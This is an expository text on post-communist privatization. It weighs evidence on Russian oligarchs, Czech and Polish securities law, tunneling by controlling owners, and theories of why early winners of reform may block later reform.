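The best-known evidence that private owners did better comes from the oil industry. Treisman compares growth in the output of oil and gas condensate (a light liquid that comes up with natural gas) from 1999 to 2003.

| In control | Companies | Growth in output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oligarchs | Yukos, Sibneft, Sidanko | 62 |
| Red directors | LUKoil, Surgutneftegaz | 46 |
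| State | Rosneft, Tatneft, Bashneft | 15 |

These were good years for any Russian oil company. Oil prices had recovered from their 1998 collapse, and the ruble had lost more than two-thirds of its value against the dollar in the second half of that year. Companies that exported oil for dollars and paid wages in rubles gained from both. But all eight companies had these advantages, so they can't easily explain why some grew four times as fast as others. Treisman credits the owners. Yukos and Sibneft, for example, hired the American oil service firms Schlumberger and Halliburton to help them extract oil more efficiently.

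Treisman uses revenue per worker to check whether the oligarchs had simply picked the best companies, with a slightly different group in which the oil company TNK replaces Sidanko. In 1996 the oligarchs' companies had lower revenue per worker than either the red directors' or the state's, which rules out the idea that they bought companies that were already doing well. They may still have bought those with the most room for improvement, since a capable buyer would look for a badly run company with good oil fields. Geology matters in the other groups too. Treisman writes that LUKoil's founder built it out of the country's best fields and refineries, while Tatneft and Bashneft depended heavily on the Volga-Urals region, whose fields were older than those of western Siberia.

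The choice of 1999 as the starting year also favors the oligarchs, because their companies invested unusually little that year. By Treisman's figures, Yukos and Sibneft together cut upstream investment, the money spent on finding and extracting oil, from $661 million in 1998 to $165 million in 1999, then raised it to almost $1.6 billion in the first ten months of 2003. LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz cut back much less in 1999, from $1,074 million to $857 million. Part of the 62 percent may therefore be recovery from a slump that came three years after the oligarchs bought in. Over the whole period, LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz invested $9.9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion for the two oligarch companies.

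Profits and share prices rose even more, but they are weaker evidence. Yukos reported 36 times as much pretax profit in 2001 as in 1996, while the price of oil rose only from $21 to $24 a barrel. The fall of the ruble explains some of the increase in profit. More honest bookkeeping may explain more of it, if less of the income went to separate trading firms. An owner who has bought out the other shareholders has less reason to hide profits from them.

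The oligarchs sometimes bought out other shareholders unfairly. Treisman describes how they increased their holdings in the companies and their subsidiaries, "breaking or at least bending the law where necessary", in some cases by issuing new shares that reduced minority shareholders' stakes. But Khodorkovsky accused one minority shareholder, the investor Kenneth Dart, of blocking the restructuring of three Yukos subsidiaries in order to be bought out at an exorbitant price. Dart owned about 12 percent of them. Whoever was right, when a parent company takes value from its subsidiaries' other shareholders, its own market value rises even if it is run no better. It is therefore hard to know how much of the fiftyfold rise in Yukos's market value between 1996 and 2003 reflected better management. Those who wanted stronger legal protection before privatization regard such losses as part of the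 harm privatization did.

The output figures don't have this problem, and they support the fairly strong conclusion that once the fights over control ended, private owners expanded production much faster than the state did, even if some of the gap came from geology and timing. They are weaker evidence for privatizing fast, because Treisman compares private companies with state companies. Testing the case for haste would require comparing companies sold quickly to insiders and favored bankers with similar ones sold later in open auctions.

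### Twenty-two business groups

The oil industry might have been an exception. In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) looked at about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. They traced ownership through more than 500 intermediate owners, such as holding companies, to identify who ultimately controlled each firm in the summer of 2003. The 22 largest private Russian groups controlled 42 percent of employment and 39 percent of sales in the sample. Their share of each entire industry's sales was 72 percent in oil, 71 percent in vehicles and 92 percent in nonferrous metals other than aluminum, but only 1 percent in natural gas, where Gazprom dominated.

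These percentages cover only the largest firms in large sectors, not the whole economy. On the other hand, Guriev and Rachinsky credited a group that owned 60 percent of a firm with only 60 percent of its sales, though it controlled all of them. They also define oligarchs more broadly than Treisman does. Their 22 groups include those of the red directors at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, as well as Tatneft, which Treisman counts as a state company.

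Guriev and Rachinsky compared sales in 2001 and 2002 at about 1,000 industrial firms, allowing for each firm's sector and region and for changes in its workforce and equipment. Compared with firms that had other private Russian owners, productivity grew about 8 percent faster in the oligarchs' firms and 11 percent faster in foreign-owned firms. The oligarchs' firms had no such lead in earlier years, and until 2002 they were less productive than other private Russian firms. Restructuring may have taken several years to show results, or the oligarchs may have recently bought weak firms and turned them around. Guriev and Rachinsky could not tell which, because they had only one survey of ownership. They also warn that the oligarchs may have chosen firms with better prospects, or that political connections rather than good management may have raised sales.

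Two of their findings fit badly with the theory that private ownership frees companies from politicians. Firms controlled by the federal government did about as well as those with ordinary private Russian owners. The estimated difference was 1 percent, far too small to distinguish from zero. Firms controlled by regional governments lagged by 10 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Only firms owned by oligarchs or foreigners showed clear gains.

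The oligarchs' firms also did not cut jobs any faster than other firms. Executives at several of the groups told Guriev and Rachinsky that they would have to cut employment by half or even two-thirds to compete with the world's leading companies, but that politics made this impossible. The "decency constraint" implies that owners of profitable companies would refuse to keep workers they didn't need. Some of Russia's richest owners were still keeping such workers a decade after the voucher auctions, which suggests that politicians kept a good deal of control after giving up the shares.

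The average oligarch held 79 percent of a firm in which he was the largest owner. A stake that large gave him little reason to steal from the company and a strong reason to improve it. But in June 2003 the ten largest families or ownership groups also held 60.2 percent of the Russian stock market, a higher share than in any other country for which Guriev and Rachinsky had figures. The large stakes that made firms more efficient therefore also concentrated ownership, at least in a country where small shareholders had so little protection.

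### What the new owners wanted from politicians

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians make demands and companies agree, refuse or pay to escape them. Companies never help write a law or ask for a tariff. Boycko and colleagues expected private owners to enter politics, but as taxpayers who would resist interference.

They were partly right. In 2000 the oligarchs took over the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, until then an association of managers of midsize factories, and began meeting regularly with President Vladimir Putin. Guriev and Rachinsky report that the union pressed for lower taxes, competent courts and private ownership of land, which would have helped most businesses. It put much less effort into banking reform or a stronger competition authority, which would have helped new rivals.

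The car industry was more openly self-interested. After the aluminum magnate Oleg Deripaska gained control of Russia's second-largest carmaker in 2000, the industry stepped up its lobbying and won high tariffs on imported used cars. Russian cars sold for $4,000 to $8,000, and Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that the tariffs protected their makers by $2,000 to $4,000 per car. The industry also campaigned successfully against joining the World Trade Organization, although the president had called membership a priority.

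Evidence on output and productivity can't settle whether such owners were a danger to the state or a useful check on it. An owner may run a factory well and still use the profits to keep competitors out. Boycko and colleagues described an early version of this in 1993. They reported that bureaucrats and managers who feared competition had captured Russia's antimonopoly committee, which was arguing that companies should merge into monopolies to make their prices easier to regulate.

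## The case for building legal controls first

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova, three legal scholars who had advised on Russia's privatization, later concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) that the country had privatized its large companies too soon. They recalled that they too had hoped the profit motive would quickly revive the economy. "The revival didn't happen," they wrote, and they blamed mainly self-dealing. They argued that a country which privatizes large companies quickly will suffer massive self-dealing unless it can already control it, and that a country just leaving central planning almost certainly can't. The three had also helped draft Russia's 1995 company law, so the country had modern rules on paper by the time of the worst abuses.

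### The controller's choice

Whoever controls a company can make money by raising its value, which benefits all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, or by taking its assets. Suppose an owner with 30 percent of the shares controls a company. Each $1 he diverts to a business of his own costs him 30 cents on his shares and leaves him 70 cents better off. To make the same 70 cents honestly, he would have to add $2.33 to the company's value.

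Diversion can profit an owner even when it is very wasteful. A factory may lose far more from the sale of a vital machine than its owner makes by selling it. The owner in this example gains as long as each dollar he takes costs the company less than $3.33, because his share of that loss is less than a dollar.

Legal penalties can change his decision, but they have to be large or very likely. If the authorities catch one diversion in ten, the penalty must be more than $7 for each dollar he took, because his expected loss must exceed his gain of 70 cents. Making him return the money would be far too small a penalty.

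Owners in Russia also had little to gain from being honest. Bidders at the voucher auctions had priced companies as if insiders would take nearly everything, and an owner who stopped taking from his company would not see its shares rise until other investors believed he had stopped. Kraakman and colleagues add that punitive taxes, corrupt officials, organized crime and an unfriendly bureaucracy could outweigh any incentive to improve a business. If these took half of all visible profit, an owner with a 30 percent stake would keep only 15 cents of every dollar he added, while money he had already hidden might escape them entirely.

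The same incentives affect who buys a company. If the state auctions a controlling 30 percent of a company that would be worth $100 million under an honest buyer, that buyer can pay up to $30 million. A dishonest rival would manage the company worse, so it would be worth only $80 million under him, but he expects to divert half of that. He would get $40 million plus 30 percent of the remaining $40 million, or $52 million, so he can outbid the honest buyer. To match him, the honest buyer would have to make the company worth more than $173 million.

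In loans for shares, the winners did not need this advantage, because the organizers kept most rivals out. Kraakman and colleagues write that Russia sold control of its largest enterprises cheaply to "crooks", who then used their skill at skimming to take money from the companies they had bought. Open auctions would have raised more money for the state, but dishonest bidders could still have won them and recovered the higher price from the other shareholders. Selling whole companies would have helped more, since a sole owner has no other shareholders to steal from.

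### The missing revenue at Yukos

Kraakman and colleagues tried to estimate how much money was disappearing from Yukos. If the company exported 25 percent of its oil at $18 a barrel in 1996 and sold the rest in Russia at $10.50, it should have received an average of about $12.40 a barrel. It reported $8.60, about 31 percent less.

A mistake about the amount exported can't explain this gap, since a company that exported nothing would still have received $10.50 a barrel. The domestic price is more doubtful. Many Russian customers in those years paid late, in goods or not at all, and if Yukos collected only about $5.50 at home, no money is missing. The estimate also doesn't show who took the money. Khodorkovsky's bank won its stake only in December 1995, and gangsters were selling some of the oil. The figures are good evidence that somebody was diverting a large part of Yukos's income, but weaker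 evidence that the new owner took all of it.

Yukos's later recovery complicates the argument. Output and reported profits rose steeply after 1999, although nobody thought Russian courts had become a serious threat to men like Khodorkovsky. By then he owned much more of the company, so he had less reason to divert money from it. An owner can therefore stop diverting money and start building up the company without any improvement in the law. But Khodorkovsky got his larger stake partly at the expense of minority shareholders, whom effective courts might have protected.

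### Czech investment funds

Russia is a poor test of the argument because so much else was going wrong there. The Czech Republic was richer and better governed, and its voucher program did not reserve large blocks of shares for managers and workers. If self-dealing came mainly from Russia's disorder or from its concessions to insiders, Czech companies should have avoided most of it.

*Investment Privatization* (2002) explains that few Czech citizens knew enough to value the companies on offer or to be active owners. Investment funds offered to do both. A citizen signed over the coupons in a voucher booklet, the fund used them to bid for companies, and the citizen became a shareholder in the fund. The government encouraged the funds, and they advertised heavily. The most famous were the Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university and promised people ten times what they had paid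 for their vouchers. In the first round of the program, citizens entrusted about 70 percent of their voucher points to funds.

This appeared to solve a problem, because millions of small shareholders could not supervise a company's manager, but a few funds with large blocks of shares could. But the people who ran the funds owned little of what they controlled. A fund might hold 20 percent of a company and pay its management firm a yearly fee of 2 percent of the fund's assets. If the fund's manager diverts $1 million from the company, the fund's holding loses $200,000 in value and the yearly fee falls by only $4,000, so the manager keeps nearly all of the $1 million.

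Controllers had many ways to tunnel. As Johnson and colleagues explain, a controller can sell a company's assets to himself cheaply, make it trade with his own firms at bad prices, or have it guarantee his debts. He can also increase his share of the company without removing anything from it, for example by issuing new shares that the other owners cannot buy. A Czech fund manager could also sell the fund's investments at a low price to a firm he secretly owned. The law let him do this off the stock exchange, so nobody else could offer more. Many funds were also closed-end, so dissatisfied investors could sell their fund shares to someone else but could not demand their money back from the fund.

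Lenders were victims too. *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, a study of privatized Czech firms by Cull, Matesova and Shirley, found evidence both of asset stripping and of what the economists Akerlof and Romer call looting. A looter borrows heavily through a company with no intention of repaying and uses the loan for private purposes. Owning a large stake does not discourage this. If the sole owner of a company worth $3 million borrows $10 million through it and keeps the money, the owner gains $10 million and loses at most $3 million when the company fails. The large stakes that gave Russian oligarchs a reason to improve their companies would therefore have done little to protect a bank that lent to those companies.

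Czech companies gained little from their new domestic owners. *Ownership and Firm Performance After Large-Scale Privatization*, which covers nearly all the medium and large firms in the Czech program, compares them with firms still in state hands. Foreign owners with concentrated stakes raised sales and profits. Domestic private owners reduced labor costs and sales without increasing profit, and overall they did no better than the state. This fits the view that new owners accomplish little where nothing restrains self-dealing, although foreign buyers may also have chosen better firms or brought better technology. The results do not show that Czech firms would have done better under continued state ownership.

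### What courts allowed

Much tunneling is legal, even in countries with experienced judges. Johnson and colleagues studied lawsuits from France, Italy, Belgium and Germany, which, like the Czech Republic, have a civil-law tradition in which judges rely heavily on statutes.

Courts judge company directors by two principles. The duty of care requires directors to act as a reasonable person would, and judges usually give them the benefit of the doubt. The duty of loyalty forbids them to profit at the shareholders' expense and lets courts ask whether a deal was fair. English and American judges apply this duty broadly, while civil-law judges tend to reserve it for deals with no business purpose. An insider in a civil-law country who can name a plausible purpose therefore has a good chance of winning.

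The family that controlled SARL Peronnet, a French company, set up another firm that it alone owned. The new firm borrowed money to build a warehouse, rented it to SARL Peronnet, and repaid the loan out of the rent. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to the company. The court ruled for the family because SARL Peronnet's sales had grown and the arrangement had a legitimate purpose. It did not consider whether the rent was fair.

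In a Belgian case, shareholders of Barro accused its French parent of withdrawing a large sum from Barro's accounts without repaying it and of diverting an important contract to itself. The court ordered that a judge review any further transfers but awarded no compensation for past ones. It saw nothing wrong in principle with a subsidiary supporting its parent, as long as the subsidiary was not in danger of bankruptcy.

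French and Belgian judges tolerated this much, so inexperienced Czech judges were unlikely to stop a determined fund manager. But weak courts can't fully explain the Czech outcome, because Polish courts were underdeveloped too. *Coase v. the Coasians* (Johnson and Shleifer 1999) contrasts the rapid growth of Poland's stock market with the near collapse of the Czech one and attributes the difference to regulation. Shleifer had earlier defended the speed of Russia's program.

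### Polish and Czech securities law

The American law professor John Coffee had reached a similar conclusion. In *Privatization and Corporate Governance* (1999), he compared the two countries and argued that Poland's stricter securities regulation, more than its company law, had protected small shareholders.

*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) supports him by comparing Polish and Czech law rule by rule. On a six-point scale of the rights that company law gives shareholders, Poland scored 3 and the Czech Republic 2, against an average of 3 for 49 other countries. The three economists thought the difference between Poland and the Czech Republic too small to explain what happened to their stock markets. But the countries' original securities laws had little in common.

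| | Poland | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Independent commission | Office of the finance ministry |
| Before public trading | Regulator's permission and a prospectus | Neither |
| Financial reports | Monthly, quarterly, semiannual and annual | Annual |
| Other news to publish | All material information | Significant adverse developments |
| Announcement of large stakes | At 10, 20, 33, 50, 66 and 75 percent | None |
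| Offer for the remaining shares | At 50 percent | None |
| Trading off the exchange | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Closed-end funds | Forbidden | Allowed |

An investor could quietly buy 51 percent of a Czech company, appoint every director and start stripping its assets. In Poland, the same investor would have had to announce the growing stake four times and then offer to buy everyone else's shares. A Polish shareholder with 20 percent could also elect a director, who might notice if assets began to disappear. Every Polish fund had to keep its assets in a trustee bank, which had to refuse any instruction that broke the law or the fund's own rules. Czech funds used such banks too, but the law did not require the banks to refuse such instructions.

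Scholars disagree about a Czech rule that made a shareholders' meeting valid only if holders of at least 30 percent of the votes attended. Glaeser and colleagues count the rule in favor of Czech law because Poland set no minimum. Coffee considered 30 percent too low. When most shareholders stay home, someone with little more than 15 percent of the votes can win at a meeting that just reaches the minimum. He was right about the danger, but the low minimum can't explain why Czech shareholders did worse than Polish ones, since Poland had no minimum.

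Enforcement mattered at least as much as the text of the laws. In the model that Glaeser and colleagues use, officials look for violations only when they have enough incentive to justify the effort. The Polish commission's only job was to supervise securities markets, and frequent company reports made violations easier to find. The commission also made brokers and investment advisers do some of the checking. They needed a license and had to engage in "honest trading", which the commission interpreted as it saw fit. Czech brokers took easy exams and had no "honest trading" requirement, and Czech securities law did not regulate investment advisers.

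The Polish commission could also punish a broker without going to court first. A broker who disagreed had to appeal, which left the broker rather than the commission to deal with slow and inefficient courts. This shows how a country with weak courts can still restrain insiders, at least if its judges are honest, as Glaeser and colleagues believed they were in both countries. Neither country made much use of criminal prosecution.

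The Czech government chose to regulate lightly. Václav Klaus, who was finance minister and then prime minister, said in 1995 that reformers only had to "apply the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago". Many observers approved. From 1994 to 1996 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gave the Czech Republic its best possible score for regulation and Poland a mediocre one. *Euromoney* rated Poland riskier for foreign investors and lenders, partly because it thought the Polish government was more likely to interfere with property. The Czech government settled its weak rules before the funds existed, so the funds had not lobbied for them. Insiders may still fight to keep bad rules once they profit from them.

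The comparison has a serious weakness. Warsaw's exchange opened with a handful of companies and added others gradually. Prague's had to take more than a thousand from the voucher program, including many that no exchange would normally have accepted, so large numbers were likely to drop out under any rules. A regulator can also watch a few dozen companies much more closely than a thousand. Poland had both a stricter regulator and fewer companies to regulate, so nobody can tell from these two countries how much each contributed. Either way, the evidence favors Kraakman and colleagues, who wanted stronger controls and a slower transfer of large companies.

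### Objections to waiting

Advocates of rapid privatization reply that managers were already stealing from state companies. Kraakman and colleagues accept that the theft would have continued under state ownership, though perhaps on a smaller scale. But they think theft does more political damage when it accompanies privatization, because it discredits the policy and can undermine later reforms. Theft by owners is also harder to undo, because a government can dismiss a state manager who steals but has to sue, buy out or expropriate an owner. But in 1992 the Russian government had so little control over its companies that its legal right to dismiss their managers had little practical effect.

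Ukraine is a more awkward case for advocates of building legal controls first. It delayed its large privatizations, and its economy did even worse than Russia's. It did little to build courts or regulators during the delay, and it had far less oil and gas to export than Russia. Its record is strong evidence against simply waiting, but it can't show how Russia would have done if it had waited and built effective controls in the meantime.

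Another objection is that regulators may learn their job only once there are private companies to regulate. Officials can copy a foreign securities law in a few months, but they can't know which loopholes will matter until somebody uses them. The Czech government set up an independent securities commission only in 1998, after years of scandals, and perhaps it would have learned nothing from waiting another five years to privatize. But regulators can learn while the market is still small, as Poland's securities commission did. Poland's securities law took effect in April 1991, little more than a year after the country's radical reforms began.

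How long a government would have to wait depends on which controls it needs. A commission with clear powers and good information can start work within a year or two. Training judges to recognize an unfair deal between related companies may take a decade or more, and Russia's reformers did not expect to hold office for nearly that long. If they had kept large companies under state ownership until the courts were ready, a different government with different aims would probably have decided whether to sell them.

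### Privatizing in stages

Kraakman and colleagues proposed staged privatization, in which the government sells small businesses early and large companies only as it becomes able to control self-dealing in them. The owner of a shop or restaurant usually runs it and has no outside shareholders to steal from, so a quick sale does little harm. A large company with thousands of small shareholders needs reliable accounts, a capable regulator and some way for those shareholders to challenge whoever controls it.

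Russia could have followed the first part of this plan fairly easily. The second part would have required the government to supervise managers it could barely control, cut their subsidies and prevent them from moving assets into private firms. A government able to do that would have had less need to hurry. Staging therefore suited Russia less well than it suited a country like the Czech Republic, which had a functioning state but chose not to regulate.

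Oil companies were probably the best candidates for delay even in Russia. Most of their wealth was still in the ground and would be there in five years, while a badly run factory might lose its customers for good. Oil is also easy to sell and has a known price, which makes it unusually attractive to a dishonest owner. But state oil companies later raised their output much more slowly than private ones, so waiting would have meant slower growth in output. The government also needed money in 1995, and without loans for shares it would have had to borrow more, spend less or collect more of the taxes the oil companies already owed.

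## The argument that early winners block later reform

Privatizing in stages only works if the government gets to the later stages. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the people who had gained most from the first reforms were a bigger obstacle to further reform than the people who had been hurt by them. In the early 1990s, most people who worried that reform would stall had expected its victims to stop it. If Hellman was right, a government that starts with weak rules can't count on fixing them later, because by then it will face rich opponents.

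### Why economists expected the losers to stop reform

The older view starts from the J-curve, a graph of living standards that dips before it rises. Closing bad factories, cutting subsidies and freeing prices cost people jobs and savings immediately, while growth may take years. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called the dip the "valley of transition". During the dip, voters have only the government's promise that things will improve, and the next government may not keep it.

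The losers also seemed better placed to organize. A steelworker about to lose a job has a strong reason to strike, while few of the millions who might gain a little from low inflation would march for it. Many advisers therefore wanted to shield reformers from voters and unions by giving more power to the executive or to technocrats.

Voters did remove reform governments in Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania, but the reforms mostly survived. The World Bank scored each postcommunist country from 0 to 1 on how far it had freed domestic prices, foreign trade and private business. Hellman found that scores fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, in Bulgaria and Slovakia, each time from 0.9 to 0.8. Privatization slowed in Poland and Lithuania after former communists won elections there, but socialist governments in Hungary and Lithuania introduced tough anti-inflation programs.

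### Profits from half-finished reform

Hellman asked who gained when a government freed some markets but kept controls on others. For example, a government might allow oil exports but hold the domestic price at $3 a barrel while the world price is $18. A manager who could buy a million barrels at the domestic price and sell them abroad would make $15 million, less transport costs.

This manager supported opening foreign trade because there was no profit without it. The next reform, freeing the domestic price, would raise the price of oil at home to about the price abroad and eliminate that profit. Suppose this reform would also raise national income by $1 billion a year, and the manager could expect a thousandth of the increase. The manager would be giving up $15 million to get $1 million. In a country of 150 million people, the $15 million costs each citizen ten cents. In the older theory,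 reform had a few angry losers and many indifferent winners, but here the few winners from the first reform have a great deal to defend, and the many people who bear the loss hardly notice it.

Other gaps worked the same way. Some managers took cheap state credit meant for production and lent it out at high interest. Bankers who profited from inflation opposed efforts to stop it, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions to protect monopolies they had a share in. These people wanted reform to stop halfway, though few wanted communism back. Hellman called this halfway state a "partial reform equilibrium".

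An election decides who governs, but reform consists of hundreds of separate decisions about licenses, tariffs and bank rules, most made when no election is near. Hellman thought a small, rich group could get its way on many of them, and his model assumed, reasonably, that the group had something close to a veto. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, legal scholars who thought Russia had privatized too soon, described managers who opposed a strong securities commission and tighter rules on self-dealing, and concluded that "what they didn't want, they didn't get".

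Fast reformers have the same problem to some extent, because a government can free prices in a day but needs years to break up monopolies. A strict enough state might keep people from exploiting the gaps in half-finished reforms. Economists often explain China's success this way, although Hellman noted many reports of corruption there.

### Output, inequality and changes of government

Hellman divided the postcommunist countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had reformed. The table shows inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it.

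| Group | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 (%) | Increase in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 (%) | Average changes of chief executive by the end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83 | 18 | Just over 3.5 |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43 | Just over 3.5 |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53 | 1 or fewer |
| Slow reformers | 72 | 30 | 1 or fewer |

The advanced reformers lost the least output, although they should have lost the most if deeper reform caused deeper recessions. The two middle groups lost more than countries that had barely reformed. Inequality followed the same pattern. The richest fifth of the population's share of income rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the advanced group and 7.8 points in the high intermediate group. In Russia it rose by 20 points.

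Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 and still reformed further than almost any other post-communist country, which counts against the idea that reformers need secure jobs. But the high intermediate reformers changed leaders as often as the advanced ones and lost about twice as much output. Frequent elections may help a country start reforming, but on these figures they don't explain why some countries lost so much less output than others.

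Hellman also found that countries with more political rights had reformed more, with a correlation of 0.78. He concluded that giving the losers a say restrains the winners. That is possible, but the advanced reformers included Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which differed from most former Soviet republics in many other ways that might have produced both democracy and reform. A collapse in output may also have caused governments to abandon reform, rather than the reverse. With so few countries, nobody can separate these explanations, and Hellman wrote that his evidence could not support causal claims. He cited work by Åslund, Boone and Johnson that found no direct link between reform and lost output after allowing for other differences, though they had not checked whether countries with intermediate levels of reform did worst. The income figures are also weak, because they come from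 household surveys and rich people had good reasons to hide their money.

The table doesn't measure the winners' influence. Even if partial reform made a few people rich, that doesn't mean they were the ones who blocked further reform.

### Slantchev's test

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the two theories against each other with about 210 yearly observations from 25 countries, ending in 1999. He had no measure of reform that covered the whole period, so he used two of its results, inflation and the change in output per person since 1987. He controlled for wealth before the transition, war, foreign investment, trade with the European Union, and the makeup of the government.

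Governments that answered to voters did better than authoritarian ones, the opposite of what we would expect if losers stop reform. For an otherwise average country, Slantchev's estimates imply inflation of about 55 percent under a democracy and more than 110 percent under an authoritarian government. Output per person would be a little under 24 percent below its 1987 level under the democracy and about 32 percent below it under the authoritarian government. Coalitions, which the older theory regards as too weak to make hard choices, also had lower inflation. The estimate was 88 percent for a one-party government and 42 percent for a four-party coalition.

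High unemployment went with lower inflation and higher output, although it should have made both worse by adding to the number of angry voters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government that cuts subsidies will probably cause unemployment and reduce inflation at the same time. Still, if jobless voters had regularly forced governments to retreat, the figures ought to show some sign of it.

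Some evidence favored the older theory. Governments that lasted longer had somewhat better results, although the effect was weak in democracies, where, under the theory, it should matter most. And when unemployment was very high, authoritarian governments controlled inflation slightly better than democracies did.

Slantchev considered his results strong support for Hellman, but they are stronger evidence against the older theory than for Hellman's. He could find no way to measure the winners' influence across countries, so he used the level of democracy as a stand-in. Democracies might also do better because they have a freer press or more competent officials, and his test could not separate these explanations from Hellman's.

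### Owners who expect others to steal

Unlike Hellman, Russia's reformers expected early winners to support later reform, because people who had grabbed property would soon want to keep it and would need courts and honest officials to do so. Shleifer and Vishny wrote in 1998 that institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around". Observers of Russia applied similar reasoning to Gazprom, asking why anyone would steal from the company when they could make billions by owning it.

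Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang?*, model how this could fail. Each owner either invests in a company or strips its assets. Investing pays much better under the rule of law, because an investor needs contracts that courts will enforce. An owner who strips assets doesn't need such courts and may have reason to fear them. The country's chance of getting the rule of law depends on how many owners support it.

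In their numerical example, an investor earns 1 under the rule of law and 0.25 without it. Owners differ in their skill at stripping, and their returns from it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the rule of law is established is the square of the share of owners who want it. If owners expect half to want it, they put the chance at a quarter. Investing then has an expected return of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44, so the 56 percent of owners who can make more than that by stripping will strip. The table repeats the calculation for other expectations.

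| Owners expected to strip (%) | Chance of the rule of law (%) | Expected return from investing | Owners who then strip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 81 | 0.86 | 14 |
| 30 | 49 | 0.62 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.44 | 56 |
| 67 | 11 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.26 | 74 |

If all owners are sure that nobody will strip assets, nobody does. But if they expect even a tenth of the others to strip, 14 percent will do so, which gives more owners a reason to join them, until two-thirds are stripping. The chance of the rule of law is then one in nine. Owners end up in this position because each takes the others' behavior as given, even though none could earn more by stripping in a lawless country than by investing in a lawful one.

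With different numbers, the model can also have a stable outcome in which most owners invest and support the law, so it shows that the reformers' hope could fail, but not that it had to. Only people who control companies have a say in the model. Workers, small shareholders and customers would gain from honest courts, and if they had votes too, the chance of getting such courts would fall less steeply as owners turned to stripping assets.

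In other respects, Hoff and Stiglitz's assumptions favor the reformers, since no owner in their model is powerful enough to buy special treatment from the state. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *The Transition Process in Postcommunist Societies*, also argue that owners who had already stripped their companies might not want the law to protect what they had taken, because they have less left in the country to protect and a legal system with any claim to justice might not defend their gains. Such owners could also send the money abroad and rely on foreign courts. Between 1995 and 2001, $15 billion to $20 billion or more left Russia each year, about 5 percent of GDP.

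The model implies that countries rich in oil and minerals should have more trouble, because such goods are easy to strip and sell. In a 1999 survey, an average of 68 percent of firms in three resource-rich countries didn't trust the legal system to uphold their property and contract rights, compared with 40 percent in six countries with few such exports. But distrust was highest, at 74 percent, in Moldova, where fuel and minerals made up the smallest share of exports of any country compared. Hoff and Stiglitz thought the sample was too small to settle the question.

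### Owners who can protect themselves

*Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (Sonin 2002) argues that the richest people, such as Russia's oligarchs, oppose good courts because they do better without them. They can pay for guards, lawyers and friendly officials, who protect their property and also help them take other people's.

Everyone in the model divides their wealth between spending, production and protection. If the state's protection is incomplete, some of the capital that people put into production then changes hands. A person who invested k in production and h in protection ends up with

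K × (k × h^θ) / S

where K is everyone's productive capital added together and S is the sum of k × h^θ for everyone. The number θ stands for how badly the state protects property. When θ is 0, h makes no difference and people keep what they invested.

Suppose θ is 1, one person has $30 million and a hundred others have $3 million each. Everyone puts a third of their wealth into production and a third into protection. The rich person puts $10 million into each, so their k × h is 100 (in millions squared). For each of the others it is 1. The rich person gets half of the total capital of $110 million, which is $55 million for the $10 million they put into production. Each of the others gets back $550,000 of the $1 million they put in. Society has also spent $110 million on protection, which produced nothing.

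In Sonin's model, richer people prefer weaker public protection, but most people, including most of the fairly rich, want it to be complete. He assumes that wealth follows a lognormal distribution, with a few very rich people at the top. Under this assumption, the person who decides policy prefers weak protection only if their wealth is at least two standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale. This puts them in roughly the richest 2 percent, however unequal the country is. Inequality therefore produces bad courts only if a very small group also controls policy.

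If it is, the country can get stuck with weak protection, high inequality and slow growth. This result also requires that people can't borrow freely, so that the poor have less to invest after the rich have taken from them, and their children start with less. Greater inequality can also reduce what the rich have to gain by taking more, which works against this outcome but may not be enough to bring full protection.

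The model leaves out fights among the rich, which could give them a reason to want a neutral judge. According to Sonin, Russia's oligarchs rarely clashed until 1997, when they fought over a large stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest. During that fight, Vladimir Potanin's bank, UNEXIM, announced that it was campaigning for the rule of law. At least one of the new owners therefore eventually asked for what the reformers had expected them all to want. Sonin quotes Stiglitz, who wrote that demands for the rule of law had come from the oligarchs, but only "as they have seen their special influence on Russia's rulers wane". That fits the model, but it also means that the oligarchs came to want the rule of law when they had less power to obtain it.

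### Firms that paid for laws

Hellman and two colleagues later looked for direct evidence of the influence his first paper had assumed. In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Hellman and Kaufmann report in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* that interviewers met managers or owners face to face, usually at 125 to 150 firms per country and at 550 in Russia. They asked whether private payments to members of parliament, ministers, judges, central bankers or parties had affected the firm. The researchers also identified firms that had made such payments themselves to influence laws and rules, and called them captor firms.

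Hellman and Kaufmann report in *State Capture in Transition* that these captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms in countries with a lot of state capture. They were also more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. In countries with little capture, they had few advantages. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, and their property was less secure. This is close to Sonin's account, in which a few have private protection and everyone else is weakly protected.

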